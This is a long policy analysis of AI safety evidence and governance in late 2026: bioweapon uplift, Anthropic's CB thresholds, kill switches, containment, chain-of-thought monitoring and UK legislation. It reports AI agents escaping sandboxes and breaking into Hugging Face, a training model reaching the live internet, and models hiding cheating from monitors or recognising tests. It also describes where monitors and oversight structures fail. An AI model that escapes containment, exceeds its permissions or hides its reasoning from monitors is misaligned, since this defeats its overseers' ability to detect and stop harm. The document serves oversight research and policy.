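*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm that a success causes. In an invented example, there are 10 attempts a year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people, so the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the toll rises to 200, and if it also doubles the number of attempts, to 400. Anterola and colleagues found the public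 evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical threshold. Of these three factors, the trial measured only the chance of success, although it also found that AI users were more likely to start the tasks.

The models are also out of date. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and used older models for most of the trial. Stronger models and people's growing experience with AI might both help novices more. Repeating the trial with current models would be very useful, but it would have to be much bigger. If the success rate without AI stayed at 6.6 per cent, researchers would need more than 500 participants for a good chance of detecting a doubling with AI.

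### Why models do better on paper

AI looks much more capable in written tests. Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices.

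One reason for the difference is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. On one task in the trial, the models often recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI first requested supplies sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Laboratory work also takes physical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show people what to do with their hands. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

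Some participants may have used AI badly. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But on the easiest core task, the only one with enough successes to analyse this way, participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. More use alone would probably not have helped, though better training might have.

Developers also ask experts to work with a model on a realistic problem, and other experts grade the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from one such exercise in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done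 with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

However, no report in these exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model relied on loosely relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were. So it seems to help experts produce a plan about seven times as fast, but the plan would probably fail. An expert might be able to repair it, but a novice would be unlikely to realise that it needed repairing.

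### How Anthropic sets its thresholds

Companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone has conclusive evidence about it. Anthropic uses two thresholds, which roughly match the distinction between novices and experts. It defines them in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that reports the model's safety tests.

- CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.
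- CB-2: the model could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

*CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. Most participants in the laboratory trial had slightly less than that, so the trial is relevant to CB-1 but provides very little evidence about CB-2.

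Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The *Opus 5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic seems to look for reasons a model could not replace a scarce expert and check whether they still apply, rather than use a single pass mark. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

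These judgements affect what the public can use. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, blocks most biology research requests and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations doing legitimate research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic says that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and that its safeguards are just as robust.

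Anthropic also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold during the year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to make the threshold harder to meet.

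The difference may have mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic placed it below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to cross the threshold under the old wording. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the practical effect was probably limited, because Anthropic added protections against help with new weapons anyway.

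### Whether tests would catch a sudden jump

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement is large enough to matter. He expects that someone will eventually overcome the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is not convinced that Anthropic will detect this in advance by judging models this way.

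Simple arithmetic supports his concern. Suppose a project needs five abilities, and a model is 90 per cent reliable at four of them and 5 per cent reliable at the fifth. Its average score is 73 per cent, but the project succeeds only about 3 per cent of the time. If the next model reaches 90 per cent on the fifth ability, the average rises to 90 per cent and the chance of success to 59 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the average would see a good but fairly ordinary improvement and miss the much larger rise in the chance of success.

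Anthropic partly addresses this by focusing on the particular weaknesses that hold a model back, but finding them takes a lot of expert time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights how much the risk decision depended on tests run by people. Anthropic made three such decisions between the start of September and early November. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested.

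The LessWrong post on warning levels sensibly proposes that companies keep the existing thresholds but add intermediate levels based on which bottlenecks a model has removed. For example, if a company said in advance that it was relying on a model's poor judgement of new ideas to limit the risk, outsiders would know which improvement should worry them. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies currently often rely on private tests, and that outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

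### The thinner evidence on chemical weapons

The Turing Institute names chemical and biological misuse as a single threat, and Anthropic's thresholds also cover both, but most of the evidence is about biology. The laboratory trial included no chemical weapons task, and Anterola and colleagues analyse only biological risk. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview had about one page on chemical risk and nine on biological risk. Its automated tests of Mythos 5.1 covered only biology, although the tests run by people covered both subjects. One of the two scenarios in the Mythos 5.2 exercise seems to have been about chemistry, so the gap may be narrowing.

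Putting biology first is reasonable because a disease can spread from person to person, while the damage from a chemical attack depends largely on how much the attacker makes and releases. The worst biological attack could therefore do much more harm than the worst chemical one. But the two kinds of weapon require different skills, so a weak result in biology does not show that AI offers little help with chemistry. Anthropic's conclusions about chemical weapons deserve less confidence than its conclusions about biological ones.

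### Who has shown an interest

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5, discussed the risk in a speech on 13 October 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said that of the ways people might misuse AI, he gave the most weight to its potential to increase the threat from bioweapons, which was "not yet realised". He described two dangers: people with little skill might gain dangerous knowledge, and AI might generate entirely new pathogens. These correspond fairly closely to Anthropic's two thresholds.

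MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. McCallum said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons over the past 25 years but had not found them easy to obtain. He gave no example of a terrorist using AI to pursue one. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre this year to "separate the bluster from the realities".

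The known cases of worrying biological research with AI instead involve scientists and state-backed research groups. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. In one, a user from a military research institute tried to get around Claude's refusal by disguising their connection to reach less restricted models.

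That article's headline overstates the evidence. Research on vaccines and treatments often uses the same methods as research on weapons, and Anthropic says it is hard to tell what a user intends. Its head of threat intelligence says users rarely ask for a weapon outright. They ask for specialised help with small parts of a project, which makes it difficult to judge both their purpose and how much the AI helps them.

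### Physical barriers

The main reason to doubt that AI will soon make these weapons easy for terrorists to obtain is that they lack more than information. They also need a place to work, equipment, supplies and practical skill. The laboratory trial supports this argument. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. Even so, 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core tasks. A novice without that support would presumably do worse.

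This argument is much weaker for trained scientists with good laboratories, such as those in Anthropic's five cases. It could also weaken for novices. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply if people connect AI to tools that automate laboratory work, since a machine could then supply some of the practical skill. A low success rate is also only partly reassuring when a single success could kill thousands of people.

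Physical barriers have an important advantage over the safeguards in AI models, because they can help whichever model an attacker has. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, but they would still need supplies and somewhere to work. Checks on who can buy specialised supplies or use a suitable laboratory would be useful even if AI provided no uplift. They would do little to stop a government that wanted a chemical or biological weapon, because it could use its own laboratories.

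## Whether AI systems can be monitored, contained and shut down

The Turing's report says a kill switch (a means of shutting down a deployed AI system on command) is still a metaphor, not a proven solution, according to Qazinform. It also says that developers must deliberately build monitorability "into or alongside future models", and that verification should cover the people, organisations and processes around a model as well as the model itself. Evidence from the autumn of 2026 supports all three claims fairly well. Developers can generally stop a model on their own machines once they notice a problem, but problems may become harder to notice, and nobody can reliably stop a copy that has left those machines.

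### What a kill switch would cut off

People could cut off an AI system at several points, but something might keep running in each case.

| Target | Who could cut it off | What might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The person or company using it | Other agents it has started or instructed |
| An agent's passwords and permissions | The organisation that issued them | Access it has obtained from somebody else |
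| A model on its developer's servers | The developer | Copies on other people's computers |
| A data centre | Its owner, or a minister with the legal power | The same model in other data centres |

Tools for the narrower cases already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft business called Agent Kill Switch, which targets the resources agents need to run. A company could use such a tool to stop its own customer-service agent. It would be less useful against agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, some of which collected passwords belonging to others.

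Copies of open-weight models are the hardest problem because nobody can recall them. The last chance to stop such a model is when its developer decides whether to release it. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed safeguards for such "irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

A shutdown also harms everyone who relies on the system. Suppose closing a data centre would cost hospitals, banks and other customers £100 million, and a runaway system inside it might do £2 billion of damage. A minister who considered only the money should close the data centre if the chance of that damage is above 5 per cent. But if copies elsewhere would do three-quarters of the damage anyway, closing it prevents only £500 million of harm, and the minister should wait until the chance is above 20 per cent,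 by which time it may be too late. The decision would be much easier if customers could manage for a day without the system.

### The argument in Parliament

Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, had earlier proposed a kill switch as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let the Secretary of State order data centres in the UK to shut down as a last resort. ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the proposal, reports in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

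The power would apply if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment also covered drills and High Court challenges. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the Hugging Face break-in would be the first of many incidents if nobody acted, and he appealed to the House of Lords.

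Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled an amendment there in early September. He said ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". The government rejected the idea on 11 September, as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also said companies are responsible for the safety of their products, though officials were still considering narrower measures.

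The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar objection in Hale's (2026) article *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. He says a switch in one country would not protect that country from superintelligence built in another.

This objection is strong against relying on a British kill switch for protection from superintelligence, but weaker against the amendments, whose supporters wanted an emergency power and did not claim it would turn off AI everywhere. If a dangerous agent were running on British machines and its operator could not or would not stop it, the power would put a minister in a better position to act. It would matter in few cases, because most operators would want to stop such an agent themselves and could do so faster than a minister.

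Dependence on foreign suppliers also limits the power, because a British minister cannot order an American data centre to close, even if a British public service runs on a model there. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords' proposal but told ITPro that it "only solves half the problem" of national security. His company would gain if Britain bought more of its computing at home, but his point is reasonable.

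### What would prove that a shutdown works

The institute wants scientists to work out what evidence would show that people can safely shut down a deployed system. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. This is weak evidence because Fladgate does not name the developer or give a cause. If the account is right, people could still shut the model down, but automatic shutdown matters most when an agent works faster than people can respond.

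Drills would help, but it takes many of them to prove much. If a company runs 50 drills and all of them succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. It would need about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. The drills would also have to include difficult cases, such as an agent that has handed its work to other agents. And since models increasingly recognise tests, a model might behave differently in a real emergency.

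The most detailed official advice on this is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), a US spy agency (NSA) and the US civilian cyber defence agency (CISA). It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", the name President Trump has chosen for official documents, so the term does not imply that the systems exceed human abilities.

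According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want companies to have shutdown policies for when an agent does something unintended, a control fails, or a monitor breaks or is tampered with. After a shutdown, companies should preserve enough of the model and its surroundings for investigators to study. Before restarting agents, they should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. Such a check might have helped OpenAI in July, when it restarted its tests after agents had crashed an internal server.

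### Containment as a research problem

Containment limits what an AI system can reach, so less depends on stopping it in time. In *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) considers kill switches no longer viable and thinks containment is a better approach for businesses.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Its own models work inside sandboxes, which restrict what they are allowed to do, and virtual machines, which separate their work from the underlying computer. A further barrier cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to get past these barriers.

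Such barriers work only if people set them up correctly. In September a model in training exploited a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That is quick for a human response, but an agent that acted every ten seconds could take more than 100 actions in 18 minutes.

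Adding barriers helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because a single fault can defeat them all. If each of three barriers fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a fault that defeats all three at once, such as a flaw in software they share, the total chance of failure is about 2.1 per cent, roughly 20 times higher. Models that are better at hacking will find more of these shared flaws, so a barrier that held against last year's model needs testing again.

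AISI had to improve its own containment after agents in one of its tests acted against real people in the summer. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A sandbox can also let an agent learn too much about the outside world. In April the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Such knowledge might help an agent recognise a test.

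Strict containment suits training and testing better than everyday use, because an agent without access to outside systems cannot book a flight or repair a company's website. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and other controls as its models gain wider access. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control, which containment depends on, has not kept up with AI's capabilities.

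### Reading a model's reasoning

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, explains that people can monitor an AI system by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence. One of the most useful kinds of evidence is the chain of thought, the working that many models write in ordinary language before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text for signs of trouble. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised, which a record of the actions alone would not have shown.

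In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and other organisations called chain-of-thought monitoring a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile.

An OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, set out ways to measure how well models can be monitored. One kind of test changes a task, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Other tests check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, or whether the result has some property the monitor should catch. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The researchers judged frontier models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

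*Monitoring Monitorability* also suggests that companies could make AI easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance, but it uses more computing power overall. Asking a model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

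### Why this visibility may fade

Training a model's chain of thought can make it less useful for monitoring. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. The developer would then see cleaner reasoning and might think the problem had gone away.

However, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that rewarding good reasoning steps might make a model safer but could require training on its chain of thought. The brief says that future research might justify this even if it makes the model harder to monitor.

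A model's reasoning could also become harder to see without any such training. A stronger model may write out fewer steps because it does more of the work internally. Developers could also build models that do most of their reasoning in numbers that people cannot read. Written reasoning also takes time and computing power, so companies have a commercial reason to shorten it.

In September, OpenAI's technical document for GPT-6 Astra described a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and its first to reach its "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI called the decline serious but said the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it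 needs for complex tasks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This would offer some protection, because a complicated attack also takes a lot of reasoning. But it may not last, since a stronger model might not need written reasoning for the same tasks.

According to Fladgate, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the version after GPT-6 Astra, at the end of September because of reduced monitorability, and this led President Trump and the Speaker of the House to call the heads of AI companies to a meeting at the White House. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a monitorability measurement even when that delays a product. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier despite a substantial decrease in monitorability, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a decline the company will accept. This would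 be much easier to judge if OpenAI set and published a limit before training its next model.

### How much monitors catch

Anthropic tested its automated monitoring with 40 simulated attacks and described the results in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught 8 every time. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so it caught between 23 and 47 per cent of attempts overall. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

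OpenAI's newer monitoring seems better. It first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, then has other models review the reasoning and actions, and alerts a person if the evidence is serious enough. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

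False alarms are a problem at scale. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others will produce 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. With more than 99 per cent of alerts false, the people reviewing them may stop taking them seriously.

Most organisations that use agents have far fewer resources for monitoring than OpenAI. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every step would be very expensive, and several companies would each hold part of the record. Real-time checks cost even more. Anthropic found that one kind could add over 20 per cent to the cost of running a model.

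Reading a model's internal activity directly might eventually make up for less readable reasoning. OpenAI named this as one possible way to strengthen its monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios. So far, OpenAI uses it alongside the written reasoning, which other models still read after a first check of internal activity.

### Checking more than the model

Checking a model means testing how it behaves, while checking the whole system would also mean establishing who can change an agent's permissions, who reads the alerts overnight and whether that person has the authority to stop the agent.

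Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes how researchers from the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI studied the agents that write code inside AI companies, using three safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The methods are designed to find dangers that arise from how parts interact, even when each part works correctly. The researchers applied them to an imaginary developer based on public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found several weaknesses that tests of a model would miss.

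- Authority: the public record names a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but none that can withdraw the approval.
- Timing: the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a coding session only after it ended. A warning could therefore arrive after the company had already adopted the code.
- Updates: a new model starts work immediately, while the monitor may still judge it by rules written for the old one.
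- Independence: the human reviewer reads the agent's own explanation of its code, and tends to accept it.

The problems can reinforce each other. If an agent has a consistent blind spot, its code and tests gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge later work, and reviewers may stop seeing the fault as unusual. All of these problems can occur within the traffic that is monitored, which OpenAI said was about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic.

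The analysis relies on what companies had disclosed by June, so someone inside a company may hold the authority that seems to be missing, even if the company had not disclosed it. To verify this, inspectors would have to interview staff and examine records. They could also run a surprise drill to measure how long the company takes to withdraw a model.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, makes proposals to developers on some of the same problems. It argues that AI's progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while models are still being developed. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the paper as guidance on weaknesses in training and testing, and ITPro reports that AISI sees a need for monitoring and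 sandboxing. AISI says it hopes to work out good practice with the industry rather than impose requirements, and this work could later inform formal technical standards.

The American practices came out four days later and are also voluntary, but they concentrate on incidents. They usefully go beyond the model itself by calling for independent auditors and for work to start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. That would make somebody clearly responsible for a restart, but it would not by itself fix a monitor that lags behind the model or a reviewer who trusts the agent's explanation.

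Outsiders also need a way to check what companies tell them without learning trade secrets. One important thing to check is how much step-by-step reasoning a company's models can do without writing anything that people can read. Redwood Research proposes that independent evaluators report the rough range across the company's most capable models, including prototypes it uses only internally. The evaluators would not need to see the designs, because they could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false claims. A company could probably mislead an interviewer, but it would have a harder time stopping every engineer who knew the truth from reporting it.

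## Binding rules, common standards and international verification

The Turing's report recommends that governments adopt binding rules, shared safety standards, and international testing and verification. Britain has a respected testing institute but no law on frontier AI, so companies can refuse to let the institute test their models, as one did in September 2026. Two parliamentary committees want legislation, while the government wants to agree principles with other countries first. The committees have the better argument about timing, but a British law would have a more limited reach than it might seem.

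### How Britain came to rely on cooperation

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, from 2022 the government told existing regulators to supervise the use of AI but left the development of models unsupervised. A health regulator could act on a hospital's diagnostic software, for example, but nobody supervised the company that trained the underlying model.

At the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Sunak announced that like-minded governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Until then, he pointed out in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), only the developers had tested them. The agreement was not binding. According to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, he expected binding requirements to become necessary eventually,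 but said that "so far we've got the co-operation we need". He thought that laws would take too long and that ministers needed evidence from the tests before they wrote any.

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025, the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained that the government had yet to introduce a bill. The government still had not introduced one a year later.

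### What went wrong in September

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute (AISI), although it had let similar American organisations test the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials saw this as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

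Accounts of the reason differ. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a request from Washington. ITPro found no confirmed reason, and *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit, reports that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

The evidence of American pressure is stronger for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released three weeks later, on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it would have covered Mythos 5.1 too. But AISI had tested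 GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so either Washington allowed AISI to test models after American testing was finished, or it did not apply the policy consistently.

The United States had reversed course by 12 October, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change and said the King's summit had helped bring it about. When Bloomberg asked whether the change would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

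The obvious remedy, a legal right for AISI to test models, would help when a company was reluctant or in a hurry, but much less when the American government objected. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. A British law would most naturally cover models that people can use in Britain, so it might not have applied to Mythos 5.1. In June the United States had gone further and temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If British law demanded access and an American order forbade it, an American company would almost certainly follow the American order, so Britain would lose access to the model and AISI would still not have tested it.

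### What the two committees want

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reported on 14 September. Its chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, explains that British law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, and makes the user responsible instead of the designer. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop a release they consider too dangerous.

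The committee wants a single independent regulator that can set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Low-risk systems would face lighter requirements, and the law would ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for more serious risks.

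This committee is most concerned about the people affected by AI-assisted decisions. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes evidence that people often do not know that AI helped decide their case or that they can challenge the result. The Turing Institute's idea of meaningful control includes an official's ability to challenge an AI system's proposal. The committee would give a similar power to the people affected, such as someone whose benefits an official has stopped.

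The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on the developers. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

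OpenAI's representative, Tom Duff Gordon, cited the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that his company was not "racing to the bottom". He said the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough on alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Press reports had given a different reason, which was that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Both reasons may be true, but the MPs had no independent way to check.

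The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator seems wise, since engineers will probably speak more freely to a researcher than to someone who can shut down their project.

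The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. About six of them correspond to requests described in press coverage of the Turing report.

| Gap in Britain's safeguards | Nearest request in the Turing report |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Shared safety standards |
| No legal power to get access to models | Binding rules and international testing |
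| No independent verification of safety claims | Verification of whole systems |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Research on containment |
| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | Testing and verification |
| No mandatory incident reporting | None |
| No power to halt development or deployment | Research on whether shutdown works |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | None |
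| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None |

Some of these matches are loose. For example, the Turing Institute wants scientists to find out whether a shutdown would work, while the committee wants somebody to have the power to order one. The full Turing report may also cover subjects that journalists left out.

Incident reporting is the most useful addition, as the summer's break-ins show. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach months late, and the first organisations that Anthropic contacted about its own break-ins had not noticed them. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but that duty seems to fall mainly on the organisations under attack, which cannot report break-ins they have not noticed. Only a reporting duty on AI developers would cover such cases.

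No official document is known to cite the Turing report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights could not have cited it, because the committee's report came out nine days earlier. Neither the summary of *Guardrails for growth* nor the prime minister's statement of 30 November on AI safety mentions it. The committees and the institute were reacting to many of the same incidents, which is enough to explain the overlap. The Turing's staff may have had some influence in private, but there is no public evidence of it.

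### The government's answer

The government wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). It is pursuing them mainly through the Manchester Compact, an agreement that Burnham hopes the G20 will reach during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" as a starting point.

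- Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Openness: developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent checks: outside experts can examine how developers manage the risks.
- Public benefit: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

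Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the laboratories, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the Commons committee's chair, Byrne (2026). Byrne replied that the principles echoed much of his committee's report. They do, but they omit liability and whistleblowers and set no penalty for a company that breaks them.

AISI will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's help to other countries and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

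The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If models keep improving at the rate AISI estimated in February, by then they will be able to complete hacking tasks almost six times as long as they can now. The Straits Times reports that Burnham accepts the world cannot wait for the summit. The Commons committee wants him to publish his negotiating objectives within three months of its report, and argues that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

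The best argument for the government's order is that Britain depends on American goodwill. A law aimed mainly at American companies might annoy Washington into cutting off AISI again, and Britain would then know less about the newest models than it does now. But the absence of such a law did not stop Washington from restricting access in September.

Indecision may explain some of the delay. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the Financial Times called Burnham's focus on AI a significant shift from July, when the subject had seemed largely peripheral to the prime minister.

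### Would rules protect the biggest companies?

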